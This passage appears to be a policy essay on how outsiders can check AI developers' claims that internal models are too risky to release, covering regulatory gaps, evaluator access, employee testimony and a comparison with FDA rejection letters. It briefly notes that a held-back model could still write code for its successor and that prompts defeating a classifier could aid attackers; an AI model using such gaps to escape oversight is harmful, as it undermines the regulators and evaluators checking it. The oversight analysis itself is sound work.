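Outsiders have difficulty checking a model that a developer uses only internally, for three reasons. First, many duties begin when a developer places a model on the market, and it is often unclear whether they apply to one that only its staff use. Second, an assessment describes the model on one date, while engineers go on training it and connecting it to new tools. Third, regulators and reporters can see that a product is on sale, but they may not know that an internal model exists.

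A developer that announces a hold narrows the third gap slightly, since outsiders at least learn about the model. But the other two gaps remain, and the hold keeps the model in the category that the law covers worst. Suppose OpenAI's engineers had kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the company shelved it. Customers would have been safer, but the model could still have written code for its successor, and many of the rules for released models would not have applied.

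The other 2026 paper on this subject, by Charnock and colleagues, focuses on what developers should report. It proposes regular reports that would show regulators what a model is doing inside the company and reduce the problem of outdated assessments. If a developer had declared a model unready for customers, a regulator could then ask why it was ready for staff. The developer would have to give a reason, and there may be a good one, such as tighter monitoring or a small number of users.

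Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It therefore calls for evaluators to have access during training. That access would also help them check a not-ready claim, because someone who had watched the model for months would know whether its faults were new when the company announced the hold.

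### What employees can add

Employees already know much of what regulators would want to find out. The Axios article of 24 November by Mills, based on more than two dozen sources, broadly supports OpenAI's description of GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's decision to limit internal use of one model. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*, some insiders wanted new training to stop, and employees feared that their leaders would put profit before safety. Employees who distrust their leaders have little reason to help them with publicity, so their warnings are more credible than a press release.

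In the replies IBTimes UK reported, neither company disputed the descriptions of the models. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases, and Anthropic's said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". The lack of a denial is only weak confirmation, because a company that is already holding back a model loses little by letting stand reports that make its caution look justified.

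The number of sources is weaker evidence than it seems of how common the worry is. Suppose the two companies had 10,000 employees between them and only 1% were alarmed. A reporter who reached a quarter of those 100 people would have more than two dozen sources. She could have the same number if half the staff were alarmed. Readers also can't tell how many of the sources saw a failed test themselves and how many heard about it from the same colleague.

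It is also hard to question unnamed sources about details. To support a particular claim that a system is not ready, an employee would have to identify the model, the test and the date, which might reveal who had spoken. Representative Greg Casar of Texas said the public deserved to hear from these employees directly. Lawmakers could question each of them under oath, in private if necessary, about what they had seen.

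Employees have reason to be careful. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved in METR's work on the Hugging Face attack. thezvi writes that the company's ostensible reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration, and he worries that this will discourage others from talking to the new assessors. One of the three, Mikita Balesni, has since said publicly that he saw auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access and asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Because he gave his name, others can check whether he was in a position to know, and they also know that he has a grievance.

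SB 53 protects some employees, mainly those who assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, when they report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the authorities. An engineer who reports that a delay is fake isn't reporting a danger. She might still be reporting a violation if the company made a false statement about risk, but she would need to know the law quite well to rely on that, and she might not belong to the protected group.

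### What drug companies left out

Medicine offers a rare chance to compare what a company told the public about a delay with what an outside examiner had told the company. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides it can't approve a drug in its present form, it sends the manufacturer a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The FDA long treated these letters as confidential, so the public learned about them mainly from the manufacturers.

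Lurie and colleagues had access to the letters through the FDA and compared them with the manufacturers' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs and associated public announcements from sponsors* (*BMJ*, 2015). They examined all 61 drug applications that initially received such a letter from the agency's main drug centre between August 2008 and June 2013. They divided the letters into 687 statements, sorted these into seven broad and 64 narrower types of deficiency, and looked for matching statements in the press releases.

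Only 93 of the 687 statements in the letters, or 14%, had a match in the companies' press releases. The companies issued no press release about 11 of the letters, and for another 13, the release matched nothing in the letter. Seven letters reported higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this.

The 14% figure counts every statement equally, so a company that disclosed one grave fault and left out nine minor ones would score 10%. The missing deaths show that many companies left out serious matters too. Companies were more open about the consequences. Of the 32 letters that called for a new clinical trial, 19 (59%) had a press release that said so. Investors and patients were therefore more likely to learn that the drug would take longer than to learn what was wrong with it.

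In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, mostly about drugs it had since approved. That September it released another 89, including some about drugs it had not approved, and said it would promptly publish new letters, with trade secrets and other confidential information removed.

AI evaluators could do the same by publishing their own list of deficiencies when a developer announces a hold, so the public wouldn't depend on the developer's summary. They could state each deficiency's type and seriousness even when they had to withhold the details. METR's table of redacted evidence is a step in that direction. However, the FDA decides what to remove from its letters, while Anthropic decides what to remove from METR's reports, within the agreed categories. An independent referee who could read the full text and rule on disputed redactions would make the two arrangements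 more alike.

The comparison has limits. A drug company usually wants approval, so it has reason to play down its product's faults. A developer that says its system isn't ready may have reason to exaggerate the system's faults, so an evaluator would also have to report the tests the system passed. Publishing the prompts that defeat a classifier could help an attacker, whereas publishing a drug's side effects doesn't make the drug more dangerous. An AI model, unlike a drug, may also have changed by the time the evaluator's list comes out.

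The FDA's letters also explain the agency's own decision, so a reader knows why the drug is not on sale. An AI evaluator describes the developer's decision, and could correctly list every fault in a model without knowing whether any of them led the developer to hold it back.
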